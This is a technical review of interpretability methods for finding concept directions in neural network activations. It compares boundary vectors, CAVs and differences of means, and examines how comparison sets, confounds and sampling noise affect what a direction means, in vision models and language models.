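Moving an activation one unit along a vector at angle θ to g changes the logit difference by |g| cos θ, so a vector that does well on one test does well on the other. If the lead is 6 and |g| = 2, the activation must move 3 units along g, but 6 units along a vector 60 degrees away from it. The shortest route is always along g, which can be found without any concept examples. A short distance therefore shows that a vector is close to the network's decision rule, but doesn't establish that it describes the digits better. Walker acknowledges that the altered images are in effect adversarial inputs, meaning images with small changes that cause a wrong answer.

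Walker also interprets the vectors in terms of pixels, by searching for the fixed-size change to an image of 8 that moves its activation furthest along the vector from 8 to 0. For both kinds of vector, the centre of the image has a negative influence. This makes sense because erasing the crossing in the middle of an 8 leaves a 0, but it gives no reason to prefer one kind of vector to the other.

### Do the directions add up?

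Going from concept 3 to concept 2 and then to concept 1 should equal going directly from 3 to 1. The addition test checks whether v(1,2) + v(2,3) is closer to v(1,3) than to the other vectors. Walker compares this with the king and queen analogies in word embeddings and reports that boundary vectors fit the pattern better than CAVs do.

Differences of means always pass this test, as in the earlier example of three hair colours, because the average of the middle digit cancels. The sum would be exact even with random digit labels. Passing the test therefore isn't evidence that a vector represents a concept, and it doesn't distinguish boundary vectors from differences of means.

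Scaling the vectors to length one makes the sum inexact, but that needn't cause a failure. If the averages of the ten digits were equally far apart, the closest of the other 89 vectors to v(1,3) would each share a digit with it and lie 60 degrees away.

The comparison with CAVs is still useful because it shows any disagreement between separately trained classifiers. Boundary vectors could also disagree, since each pair of digits has its own boundary points. Their success suggests that the direction across the gap between two clusters is roughly the same as the direction between the clusters' centres. If so, subtracting the centres would probably have worked as well.

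### Fewer pairs in deeper layers

Walker repeated part of the analysis on the vision transformer mentioned earlier, using the ten CIFAR-10 classes as concepts and one token from each layer. The number of boundary pairs fell in the deeper layers, which raises the risk of overfitting. According to the paper, the vectors nevertheless remained faithful to the relation between the concepts, and the drop in pairs gives information about the boundary.

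The fall occurs because, when two clusters are far apart compared with their width, the C point that sticks out most towards D is the nearest C point to every activation of D, and vice versa. If the three C points in the earlier example move 100 units to the right, only one pair is left, (102, 0) and (0, 0). The direction then depends on two examples, however many the analyst collected. This changes the direction little, since the long distance between the clusters dominates the difference. In the example, the single pair gives (102, 0) and the difference of means gives (106, −4), only 2 degrees apart. The geometry partly supports Walker's reply, but it also implies that the choice of method hardly matters for very well-separated concepts.

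Boundary vectors were more similar than CAVs to the boundary normals, particularly in the deeper layers. Walker expected the first result, because the method maximises exactly this similarity, and suggests that the deeper layers either have a different geometry or simply have fewer normals. The second explanation is easy to quantify. If n unit vectors have an average cosine similarity of s between different members, their average cosine similarity to the best single vector is

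√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)s).

For random vectors in a large space, s is about 0 and the result is about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 vectors and 0.25 for 16, even though the vectors have no common direction. To account for this, Walker also fits a vector to random unit vectors and shows its similarity as a baseline.

The number s avoids the problem, since its expected value for random vectors is zero however many there are. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) computes s for language models from 500 differences between contrasting prompts per concept at each layer. The paper calls it "prompt-boundary alignment", but this boundary isn't the one between concepts. Reporting s for boundary normals would show whether a single vector can represent them. A single vector couldn't represent the steps between months on a circle, for example.

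### Consistency across layers

The vision transformer experiment also tests whether the vectors at two layers match, with a measure taken from *Explaining Explainability*. The test adds the concept vector at an earlier layer and lets the network process the result up to a later layer. It then compares that activation with what comes from adding the later layer's own concept vector directly. If F is the part of the network between the layers, and a and a′ are an input's activations at the earlier and later layers, the consistency error is the average of

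|F(a + ρv) − (a′ + ρ′v′)|

over the inputs. The factors ρ and ρ′ make each added vector as long as the average activation at its layer. Between layers 10 and 11, boundary vectors usually had smaller errors than CAVs.

For four pairs of classes, including aeroplane and bird, the error was highest at layers 5 and 6 and then fell to its minimum. Walker suggests that the early layers organise images by broad features, the middle layers disentangle finer details, and the later layers refine them. This fits the accuracy of the classifiers at layer 6, but differences in activation length between layers could also explain the pattern, because the error is a raw distance. The added vectors are also large. Adding one at right angles to an activation of the same length turns the activation by 45 degrees. The scaling is meant to keep the result within the range of normal activations, but it's doubtful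 that it always does.

Finally, Walker trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a dictionary of features without using labels. The features most similar to the automobile–horse vectors responded to images showing characteristics of the target class, but randomly chosen features did not. The most similar features were closer to the boundary vector than to the CAV. The similarity grew with depth but stayed small for both kinds of vector, and Walker suspects that cosine similarity may be the wrong measure of closeness in this space.

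### Simple boundaries and uniform clusters

Walker also uses topology, the study of shape and connectedness, to test the assumptions of linear separability and homogeneity on the digits. Walker measures the geometry of each pair of digits and checks whether it correlates with the logit influence of their concept vectors.

The method measures separability by the complexity of the boundary. It links boundary points that lie within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and adds up the distances at which separate pieces merge. In the simplest version, points at 0, 1 and 5 on a line merge at distances 1 and 4, for a total of 5. A boundary made of many scattered pieces has a high total.

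Logit influence was lower where the boundary was more complex. The correlation was significant at the 5% level for both kinds of vector, and more significant for boundary vectors. Walker expected this because boundary vectors are built directly from the boundary, and takes it as further support for the method. But a closer relationship with boundary complexity doesn't show that a vector is better, and may equally mean that boundary vectors lose more influence when the boundary is complex.

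Walker measured homogeneity with Euclidicity, which is how much the neighbourhood of a point deviates from flat space. High values indicate irregular places, such as a point where two surfaces cross. Euclidicity was fairly uniform within the digit clusters and higher at their edges. Walker compared logit influence with three differences in Euclidicity: between the interior and edge of the target digit's cluster, between the interiors of the two digits' clusters, and between their edges. Influence was generally higher when these differences were small. Most of the correlations were significant, and the evidence was strongest for the difference between the two interiors.

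That last difference measures how similar the clusters are rather than how uniform each one is, so two equally irregular clusters would also have a small difference. Walker accordingly concludes that concept vectors work best when the two representations are "aligned", which is a weaker claim than that each concept must be uniform. The finding about the edges raises a doubt about the method, because boundary vectors rely on those irregular points.

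The significance levels also need caution because the observations are not independent. Ten digits give 90 directed pairs but only 45 boundaries, and each digit occurs in 18 of the 90 pairs, so one unusual digit could affect many pairs. An ordinary correlation test therefore exaggerates the evidence. The correlations also do not show that a complex boundary causes a weak vector, since similarity between the digits may cause both.

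### The missing baseline

The difference of means would have been a natural comparison. It has no random starting point, so it also solves the problem that motivated boundary vectors. It's still in use. Elisha and colleagues chose it for ConEx because earlier work had found it more robust to perturbations than classifier-based vectors.

The CAVs may also have been weaker than necessary. Logistic regression doesn't always approach the widest-margin direction, and *Probing the Probes* reports that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can lead to noticeably different vectors. Walker cites Adam's documentation, and if the CAVs were trained with Adam, part of the boundary vectors' advantage could come from the optimiser. A support vector machine would have been a better test of whether pairing points adds anything.

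Because the method relies on boundary points, it is also sensitive to individual examples. If (0, 0) in the earlier example is a mislabelled image and the analyst removes it, the boundary vector turns by 66 degrees, the widest-margin normal by 34 degrees and the difference of means by less than 5. The example exaggerates the problem because it has only three points per concept, and a boundary with hundreds of pairs would change less. The test on the whole cluster of 0s is reassuring about typical inputs, but it doesn't measure how the vector changes when the examples do. The analyst could measure that by recomputing the vector from resampled images.

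The search for neighbours is also slow. Its running time grows with the product of the two sets' sizes, and Walker's timings suggest that it grows linearly with the number of dimensions. Comparing two digits with 6,000 images each requires 36 million distances, which is manageable. Comparing all pairs of 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each would require about 500 billion, whereas the difference of means needs only 1,000 averages.

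Both networks in the study are small by current standards. In each, the concepts are the classes that the network learned to distinguish, so the network has its own decision boundary between any two of them. For concepts that a network did not learn to distinguish, such as brown and black hair, the algorithm would still find nearest neighbours, but the gap between them might not affect any prediction.

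Boundary vectors seem to have no published replications or applications. The closest later method is *IDEEA* (2026), which also matches activations across two sets in language models. It groups each set into the same number of clusters and pairs the clusters' centres one to one. It keeps a separate direction for each pair, rather than one vector for all of them, and chooses among these directions for each input. Single boundary points have less influence than in boundary vectors because each centre is the average of a cluster.

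In a later paper, *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that two sets of activations can be separable without the difference affecting the output, because a later layer can map both sets to the same point. They propose looking for directions among "centroids" instead of activations. A centroid is the gradient of the sum of a network component's outputs with respect to its input, so it describes how the component responds to small changes around that input.

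To test this, they coloured the images in FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and varied how strongly colour was related to the type of clothing. A linear classifier could read the colour from the activations even when colour was irrelevant to the task, but it could read the colour from the centroids only to the extent that colour was relevant. Walker and colleagues, in another experiment on statements in a language model, compute their directions as differences of means, and the paper doesn't cite boundary vectors.

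## How far does the choice of comparison decide the meaning?

When a concept direction is a difference of means, μ_C − μ_D, the comparison set influences it as much as the concept set does. Any change in the comparison average, μ_D, changes the direction by the same amount in reverse. Two analysts who use the same photographs of brown hair can therefore get directions with quite different meanings if their comparison photographs differ. Schnoor and colleagues call the usual choice of comparison examples "rather arbitrary" and say its effect on CAVs has been largely overlooked.

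The most detailed study of this problem is *Explaining Explainability*, by Nicolson, Schut and colleagues. They call a CAV entangled if it represents a second concept besides the one it is labelled with, meaning that images of the second concept also score higher on it than comparison images do.

### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues generated Elements, a collection of artificial images that each contain four shapes. In the simplest version, each shape is red, green or blue; a square, circle, triangle or plus sign; and spotted, striped or solid. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", so the researchers know which concepts should matter for each class. To get a CAV for red, they compared images in which all four shapes are red with random images from Elements.

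They trained a small image classifier on each of three versions of the data:

- **Independent:** every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally common.
- **One-way:** red shapes are always triangles, but triangles can be any colour.
- **Two-way:** red shapes are always triangles, and triangles are always red.

The CAVs for red and triangle had no positive similarity in the independent version and a small positive similarity in the one-way version. In the two-way version, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for red trained on different random images. This was bound to happen because, in that version, a set of all-red images and a set of all-triangle images contain the same kind of picture.

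The one-way version also gave red a suspiciously high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In the independent version, only stripes and triangle had high scores across several layers. The network correctly classified all 2,374 images of striped triangles among the 5,000 test images. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't use red and that the score is misleading.

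Perfect accuracy doesn't quite settle whether the network uses red. When every red shape is a triangle, a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle and still classify every image correctly. A better test would be to show the network red striped squares, which don't occur in that version of the data. Either way, an analyst who saw only the score could not tell whether red affects the prediction or whether the CAV for red is partly a CAV for triangles.

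In the one-way version, the concept set for red contains only triangles, while the random images contain all four shapes, so the sets differ in both shape and colour. Comparing red triangles with green and blue triangles instead would help, because shape would then be the same on both sides. The two-way version has no green or blue triangles, so this comparison is impossible there unless the analyst draws some. Even then, training never required the network to represent redness and triangularity separately.

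### "Not blue" and "not green"

The CAVs for different colours had negative cosine similarities. Nicolson and colleagues infer that the CAV for red also encodes "not blue" and "not green". They attribute this to the network, reasoning that a shape has only one colour, so red makes blue and green less likely, and training favours opposed representations for colours that exclude each other.

The comparison set could produce the same result by itself. Suppose a layer counts the red, green and blue shapes in three separate coordinates. An all-red image is at (4, 0, 0), and random images average (4/3, 4/3, 4/3). The direction for red is the difference, which is proportional to (2, −1, −1). It includes "not green" and "not blue" because the random images contain green and blue shapes. The direction for green is (−1, 2, −1), and its cosine similarity with the red direction is −0.5, even though the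 layer represents each colour independently.

With k equally common colours, the same calculation gives −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative similarities in a version with six colours and five shapes, and suggested that the larger number of alternatives was the reason. The formula supports their explanation, though the network may also represent the colours as opposites.

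Other comparisons give different directions for "red". If the comparison set contains only green shapes, at (0, 4, 0), the direction is proportional to (1, −1, 0), which includes "not green" but nothing about blue. If it contains only grey shapes, at (0, 0, 0), the direction is (1, 0, 0), which is red alone. All three directions separate red images from their comparison set perfectly, so the analyst can't use accuracy to tell which one has the intended meaning.

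### Regular and irregular blood vessels

Nicolson and colleagues also tested CAVs on a realistic medical problem, modelled on a 2023 study of skin cancer diagnosis by Yan and colleagues. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma and computed CAVs for clinical concepts, such as streaks and vascular structures (visible blood vessels). Experts had labelled each of these as regular, irregular or absent in every image. The researchers added dark corners, dark borders and rulers, three concepts that are unrelated to the disease but might influence the network.

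With 70 images per concept and random images for comparison, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate on test images, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then tried images labelled "absent" for comparison. The CAV for irregular vessels, for example, came from comparing images of them with images that showed no vessels. Accuracy rose to 60–75%, still well below the 80–90% for dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

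With the "absent" comparison, the CAVs for several pairs of opposite concepts were more similar to each other than to those for any other concept. The CAV for regular vessels, for example, had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels, and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues had expected these two CAVs to point in opposing directions, or at least to be less similar to each other than to other concepts. The pattern disappeared with random comparison images, and they suspect that it arose because both members of each pair shared a comparison set.

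They concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores. The CAVs based on random images were too inaccurate, and those based on "absent" images didn't seem to represent their labels. This is worrying because the scores looked sensible. The irregular forms mostly had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect, and the scores were similar across layers and for both comparison sets. The agreement between comparison sets is less reassuring than usual because both sets of CAVs used the same 70 images of each concept, so any peculiarity of those images would affect both.

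### Why directions with a shared comparison look similar

Geometry may explain the similarity between regular and irregular vessels. Suppose the average activations of three sets, A, B and D, form an equilateral triangle. The directions v(A,D) and v(B,D) lie along the two sides that meet at D. The angle between them is 60 degrees, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, even though A is no closer to B than to D.

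For example, the averages might be A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and D = (0, 0, 1). Then v(A,D) = (1, 0, −1) and v(B,D) = (0, 1, −1). Their dot product is 1, which comes entirely from the −1 they share. Each has length √2, so the cosine is 1/2.

If the directions form a chain, such as v(A,B) and v(B,D), the sign reverses because the average of B is subtracted in one direction and added in the other. The direction v(A,B) is (1, −1, 0), and its dot product with v(B,D) is −1, so the cosine is −0.5. With a fourth average, E, at the same distance from the other three, the possible cosines are as follows.

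| Directions | Shared set | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| v(A,D) and v(B,D) | D, as the comparison in both | 0.5 |
| v(A,B) and v(A,D) | A, as the concept in both | 0.5 |
| v(A,B) and v(B,D) | B, as comparison, then as concept | −0.5 |
| v(A,B) and v(D,E) | None | 0 |

If two directions share a set, their neutral cosine similarity is 0.5 or −0.5, not the zero that researchers often read as "unrelated" in tables of similarities. If an analyst compares each of the digits 1 to 9 with 0, and all ten averages are equally far apart, every pair of directions has a similarity of 0.5. A table of these values would make the nine digits look closely related. A value of 0.2 in that table would mean that two digits are unusually far apart, not slightly alike.

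When the distances differ, the law of cosines gives the general formula. If the averages of A and B are at distances a and b from the comparison average, and at distance c from each other, then

cos = (a² + b² − c²)/(2ab).

This formula fits both of the study's findings. Random Elements images lie in the middle of the colours, so c is larger than a and b, and the cosine is negative. Images without vessels may lie off to one side of both regular and irregular vessels, which would make the cosine positive. Random skin images have a mixture of all the labels, so their average is probably more central, which would explain why the pattern disappeared.

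Sampling noise can also produce a cosine of 0.5. Suppose that the three sets don't differ at all and that the analyst has the same number of examples of each. In a layer with many dimensions, the errors in the three averages are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so the estimated averages form an equilateral triangle too. Two directions that use the same comparison images then have a cosine of about 0.5 even though both are pure noise. Because the classifiers for the clinical concepts are so inaccurate, noise is hard to rule out as the explanation.

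The measured similarity was only 0.11. Independent noise in the two directions would lower the similarity. For example, if noise made up 78% of each direction's squared length, a true cosine of 0.5 would shrink to 0.11. Nicolson and colleagues averaged over pairs of CAVs trained with different samples of comparison images, so shared noise probably contributed less than in the calculation above. The formulas for averages also don't apply exactly to the trained classifiers they used. The geometry may therefore explain the result, but the study didn't test this.

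A more charitable reading is that the CAVs are mislabelled rather than meaningless. Regular and irregular vessels are both visible vessels, and the comparison images show none, so both CAVs could represent "has vessels". Two such vectors should be similar, like the ordinary directions for brown and black hair. To isolate regularity, the analyst would compare irregular vessels directly with regular ones. Nicolson and colleagues don't report that comparison, and with 70 images of each kind it might not have been accurate either.

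### Every systematic difference counts

A direct comparison has its own weakness, because any unintended difference between the two sets (a confound) also becomes part of the direction.

For a difference of means, the size of a confound is easy to calculate if the attributes add up independently. Suppose that women make up 70% of the photographs of brown hair and 40% of those of black hair. The direction then contains the intended contrast plus

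(0.7 − 0.4) × v(women, men).

The confound can be larger than the intended contrast. In the hair example, brown against black is (0, 1, −1), which has length 1.4. If the layer represents gender along a separate direction, and the averages for women and men are 5 units apart, the confound has length 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Gender would then account for more than half of the squared length of the "brown hair" direction. Closely related concepts are the most vulnerable, because their shared features cancel and leave only a small intended contrast.

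Some confounds are hard to notice. When Nicolson and colleagues computed CAVs for objects in photographs, the concepts most similar to "sidewalk" were bicycle, road and hedge. Many of the example photographs of hedges also showed a path or road, which may explain why hedge was on the list.

Position in the image can also be a confound, since a CAV often has separate weights for each position. Nicolson and colleagues measured the length of the CAV at each position to see which parts of the image it depends on. In their skin images, the CAV for dark borders depended mostly on the top edge. They then randomly flipped the images horizontally and vertically so that borders appeared on all sides. Flipping changed the pattern only slightly, but it made the classifiers for dark borders, dark corners and rulers more accurate.

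They also created this confound deliberately, by training one CAV on Elements images with stripes only on the left and another on images with stripes only on the right. For a network with a class "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand CAV had a high TCAV score, while the right-hand CAV's score often didn't differ significantly from chance. A confound that would spoil a direction for stripes can thus help an analyst test whether position matters.

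### Random noise or constant bias

Random comparison images and a fixed second concept tend to cause different kinds of error. The direction changes with each new set of random images, but a fixed set of photographs of black hair gives the same direction every time, along with any confound in it.

Each CAV for stripes in photographs depended more on some parts of the image than on others, but Nicolson and colleagues found that this pattern changed with the random images used for comparison and evened out when they averaged over many sets. With one fixed comparison set, any pattern due to that set would have appeared every time and could have been mistaken for a property of the concept.

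As Wenkmann and Garreau showed, the noise from N random images has a variance proportional to 1/N. For a difference of means, the total variance of the direction is exactly

tr(S_N)/N,

where S_N is the covariance of the random activations and tr adds up its diagonal. For logistic regression, they prove that the CAV approaches a fixed vector as N grows and that its remaining variation is approximately normal. The proof requires, among other things, that the random activations surround the average of the concept set, meaning that some lie in every direction from it.

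They tested this with images, tables, text and combinations of images and text. In each test, they increased N from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs at each value and measured their variance. They then fitted the curve a/N + b. The last column below, calculated from their curves for one layer of ResNet50, shows how much the variance falls when N rises from 50 to 300. If the variance were proportional to 1/N, it would fall by 83%.

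| Method | Fitted variance | Fall from N = 50 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.01 | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.10 | 51% |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.49 | 9% |

The difference of means follows the law closely. For the support vector machine, the constant term is so large that adding more random images hardly helps in this range. Randomness in the training procedure may cause this, as Schmalwasser and colleagues suggested for a similar result. To get a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many random images as possible.

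Larger sets do less to stabilize TCAV scores because some sensitivities are near zero. According to the fitted curve for logistic regression in the same layer, the standard deviation of the score falls only from about 0.046 to 0.038 when N rises from 50 to 300. Averaging over several sets works better because the variance of the average over s independent sets is proportional to 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise splitting a fixed supply of random images into several modest sets when the goal is a stable score.

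A CAV can be stable without being correct, because the vector it approaches as N grows still depends on where the random images come from. Random images of street scenes and random studio portraits would both give very stable directions for brown hair, but the two directions would differ. Wenkmann and Garreau found that using more concept examples also makes CAVs more stable, but they warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

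For a relative direction, the expected squared error of the difference of means combines both problems:

|u|² + tr(S_C)/n_C + tr(S_D)/n_D,

where u is the unwanted difference between the sets. More photographs from the same sources reduce the second and third terms but not the first. In the gender example, |u|² is 2.25. If the variance within each set adds up to 100, then 50 photographs of each hair colour give a noise term of 4, larger than the bias. With 1,000 of each, the noise falls to 0.2 and the bias is still 2.25. Beyond about 90 photographs per set, bias is the larger problem, and balancing the sets is worth more than enlarging them.

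Repeating the calculation with new samples from the same sources reveals the noise but not the bias. A fixed comparison can therefore look more trustworthy than a random one because its error stays the same each time. Random images can also introduce bias, since the concept photographs may come from a different source, but the analyst can at least choose the random images from the network's training data.

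### The same label from two collections

Researchers knew early on that CAVs depend on the examples. According to Nicolson and colleagues, Soni and colleagues reported in 2020 that changing the random seed used to sample the comparison images affected the results. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of changing the whole collection of labelled images.

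They examined one ResNet18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one CAV on ADE20k and another on Pascal, both parts of the Broden collection. Both sets of CAVs recognised the concepts well, with average areas under the ROC curve of 92.0 and 88.1, where guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. But the two CAVs for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08 (the paper's text gives 0.078 and its table 0.087). For "ceiling" it was 0.267, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

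Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are the cause. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. This difference also affects the directions for other concepts, for the same reason that "red" came to include "not blue". If an analyst compares chairs with random images from the same collection, "not dog" has 24 times as much weight in the Pascal chair direction as in the ADE20k one.

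The experiment changed the concept set and the comparison set together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the comparison. Some of the gap may also be sampling noise. Computing two CAVs from separate halves of ADE20k would show how similar two vectors can be when only the sample changes, which would give a baseline for judging the similarity between CAVs from different collections.

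The problem also affects methods other than CAVs. When Ramaswamy and colleagues labeled single neurons using two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, 60 of 123 neurons got very different labels. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They recommend using a collection that resembles the network's training data. For a relative direction, the examples of C and D should also come from the same collection, or the difference between collections becomes part of the contrast.

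### Three checks

An analyst who has compared brown hair with black hair can check whether the conclusion holds by repeating the analysis with blond hair instead of black. The two directions should differ, since their neutral cosine similarity is 0.5. If brown hair raises the logit for "hairbrush" relative to black hair but lowers it relative to blond, the finding applies to those pairs, not to brown hair in general. Replacing the black-haired photographs with a set from another source is a stricter test, because the direction should then stay the same apart from sampling noise.

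**The analyst can match the sets on other attributes**, such as gender, lighting, background and camera distance, by choosing photographs so that each attribute is equally common on both sides. If there are too few photographs for that, the analyst can compute the brown-against-black direction separately for women and for men, then give the two directions equal weight. Gender cancels within each comparison, provided that every group has enough photographs for a reliable average. Both methods work only for attributes that the analyst has thought of and can label.

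An analyst can check a direction for confounds by projecting a third concept onto it. Nicolson and colleagues projected images of triangles onto the CAV for red. The triangles scored about the same as random images in the independent version of Elements, but higher in the one-way and two-way versions. For a relative direction, the analyst can project two groups that differ only in the suspected confound. In the gender example, these could be photographs of blond women and blond men, since neither group has brown or black hair. With the numbers used there, blond women score 7.5 higher than blond men on average, while brown-haired people score only 4.25 higher than black-haired people. The supposed hair-colour direction therefore separates the average woman from the average man by more than it separates the two colours.

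If the gap remains after the analyst balances the sets, the network itself may associate the two attributes, as it could after training on the two-way version of Elements. Changing the photographs won't remove that association, which may be more interesting than the direction the analyst was looking for.

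## In language models, is the best comparison the opposite, neutral text or many other concepts?

The best comparison depends on the purpose of the direction. Comparing positive with negative sentiment suits an analyst who wants to tell the two apart, because the subtraction removes whatever they share. Comparing positive sentiment with neutral text keeps what positive and negative sentiment share, so the direction also reflects whether the text expresses any opinion. Comparing a word with the average of many other concepts can give a direction even when the word has no opposite, as with "trumpet", but the direction's meaning depends on which other concepts the analyst includes.

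### Three directions for one concept

Let μ₊ be the average activation over positive texts, μ₋ the average over negative texts, μ₀ the average over texts without sentiment, and m the average over many other concepts. The three comparisons give these differences of means:

- opposite pole: μ₊ − μ₋
- absence: μ₊ − μ₀
- many other concepts: μ₊ − m

In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) call a comparison between a concept and its opposite bipolar, and a comparison between a concept and its absence unipolar. Their bipolar example compares "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful", and their unipolar example compares the same sentence with "This film lasts two hours".

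The bipolar direction is the unipolar direction for positive sentiment minus the one for negative sentiment, because μ₀ cancels, as the random photographs did for hair colour. This doesn't make the two kinds of direction parallel. For that, μ₊ − μ₀ must equal t(μ₊ − μ₋) for some number t. Rearranging gives

μ₀ = (1 − t)μ₊ + tμ₋,

which is a point on the line through the two poles. The same holds for m, so all three directions lie on one line only if both μ₀ and m are on the line through the poles.

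Neutral text could easily lie off the line between positive and negative text. Suppose that one coordinate measures how favourable a text is and a second measures how opinionated it is. Positive reviews average (1, 2), negative reviews (−1, 2) and neutral descriptions (0, 0). The bipolar direction, positive minus negative, is (2, 0), which represents only favourability. The unipolar direction for positive sentiment, positive minus neutral, is (1, 2). It is 63 degrees from the bipolar direction and mostly represents having an opinion. The unipolar direction for negative sentiment is (−1, 2), only 53 degrees from the positive one, although the two are supposed to be opposites.

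On the unipolar direction (1, 2), a typical positive review scores 5, a negative review 3 and a neutral description 0. Ranking texts by positive sentiment with this direction would therefore put the negative review above the neutral description. The bipolar direction orders all three correctly, but it can't distinguish the neutral description from a mixed review, just as the direction for brown versus black hair couldn't distinguish a teapot from a portrait with both hair colours.

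### Word pairs and features without an opposite

Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The linear representation hypothesis and the geometry of large language models*, define concepts as contrasts. They use counterfactual pairs, which are words that ideally differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen" for male and female. They say a concept has a linear representation if the difference between the two words' vectors points the same way for every such pair. They measure angles with a "causal inner product", which makes concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, perpendicular.

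The main argument for this definition is that it specifies the alternative. Changing the gender of "king" gives "queen", whereas removing its gender gives no particular word. Both words also refer to royalty, so a difference in royalty can't become part of the direction.

Many features don't have a second value of this kind. "Table", "Tuesday" and "justice" don't refer to animals, for example, but none of them is the opposite of "animal". Park, Choe and Veitch's later paper with Jiang, *The geometry of categorical and hierarchical concepts in large language models*, extends their account to such features by giving the presence of each feature its own vector. This seems to describe "animal" better, since any single contrast, such as animals against plants, would leave out most of what isn't an animal. The extended account still allows contrasts, because subtracting one feature's vector from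 another's gives the direction between them.

### Subtracting the average word

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* subtracts the average over unrelated nouns. This method comes from Lindsey's 2025 introspection study at Anthropic, which tested whether a language model can detect a vector that researchers have added to its activations. Other studies of introspection and of images have also adopted the method.

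Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, treat each activation as the sum of a component that all words share and a component specific to the word. They subtract the shared component because it would otherwise dominate cosine similarities, as the amount of hair did in the earlier example. They estimate it by averaging across 100 words, from "gondola" to "knowledge".

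The usual alternative is to subtract the activations of one prompt from those of a contrasting prompt, such as "I talk about weddings" and "I don't talk about weddings". Wybitul and colleagues avoided this because incidental differences in wording could become part of the direction. In their example, both sentences mention weddings, so the difference between them may represent "don't" more than weddings.

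They also read the activation at the word's own tokens instead of at the end of a prompt, because in early layers the model hasn't yet passed information about the word to later positions.

To test the directions, they started from a grey image and adjusted it until its activations in Gemma 3 4B, which accepts both text and images, pointed along the direction for a word. GPT-5 then guessed what the image showed. For directions from layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and more than 70% of the seasons when the question named the category. Without that hint, it reliably recognised only animals. This is good evidence that the subtraction leaves content specific to the concept, though it doesn't show that another comparison would do worse.

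Concept vectors can still vary along a common axis after an average is subtracted from them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that a single axis accounted for 18.4% of the variance among its 500 concept vectors. One end of this axis promoted words like "facts" and "knowledge", and the other promoted "confused" and "ambiguous". A vector for "bread" may therefore also include something like how definite the concept is.

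Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives a relative direction between the two words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* added such differences to the activations of Gemma3-27B and tested whether the model detected an injected thought. Both A − B and B − A triggered detection for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts whose own vectors the model detected relatively often, and for 3.2% of 1,000 pairs whose own vectors it rarely detected. If detection depended only on movement along one line, a vector and its reverse couldn't both trigger it. Reversing a relative direction therefore doesn't always reverse its effect on the model, although it reverses the sign of every projection onto it.

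Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, use both kinds of comparison in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For concrete nouns such as "dust" and "trumpets", they subtract the average over 50 baseline words. For abstract concepts such as betrayal and appreciation, they average over 20 sentences that express the concept and subtract the average over 20 that express a contrasting one. This division is sensible but doesn't fit every case, since their abstract concepts include Fibonacci numbers, for which the language model that wrote the sentences had to invent a contrast.

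When Hahami and colleagues added a vector at one of ten sentences, the model identified the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. These results average over ten concept vectors, so they don't establish which comparison works better. The experiments also show that a vector can have effects unrelated to its concept. Adding a vector made the model more likely to report an injected thought, but it also made the model more likely, by almost exactly the same amount, to answer "yes" to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

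### Calm against the other emotions

Unrelated nouns are a rough substitute for neutral text, but averaging over related concepts has a different effect. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic identified emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed the model's behaviour by intervening along them (*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, 2026). *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues computed each emotion's direction relative to the mean of all the other emotions.

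Comparing an emotion with many other emotions doesn't require an opposite, which helps with emotions such as nostalgia that have no obvious one. It also removes what emotional texts have in common. If the comparison used unrelated nouns instead, that shared part would remain, and the directions for calm and anger would look similar because both are emotions.

Scherbakov and colleagues object that most of the other emotions are negative. A direction for calm then mostly represents pleasantness rather than the difference between calm and anxiety, and its meaning changes with the set of emotions. An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Let the first coordinate measure pleasantness and the second agitation, with these averages:

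| Emotion | Pleasantness | Agitation |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 | −2 |
| Anxiety | −1 | 4 |
| Anger | −4 | 4 |
| Sadness | −4 | −4 |
| Boredom | −3 | −4 |

The four emotions other than calm average (−3, 0), so the direction for calm is (5, −2), which is mostly pleasantness. The direction from anxiety to calm is (3, −6), which is mostly a lack of agitation. These two directions are 42 degrees apart. Now suppose the researchers add four pleasant, lively emotions that average (3, 4), without changing the texts about calm. The average of the eight other emotions becomes (0, 2), and the direction for calm becomes (2, −4), which is parallel to the direction from anxiety to calm.

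They also object that if a language model writes the stories for each emotion independently, the stories may differ in topic, style and plot as well as in emotion, and these differences become part of the directions. They say projecting out neutral components reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

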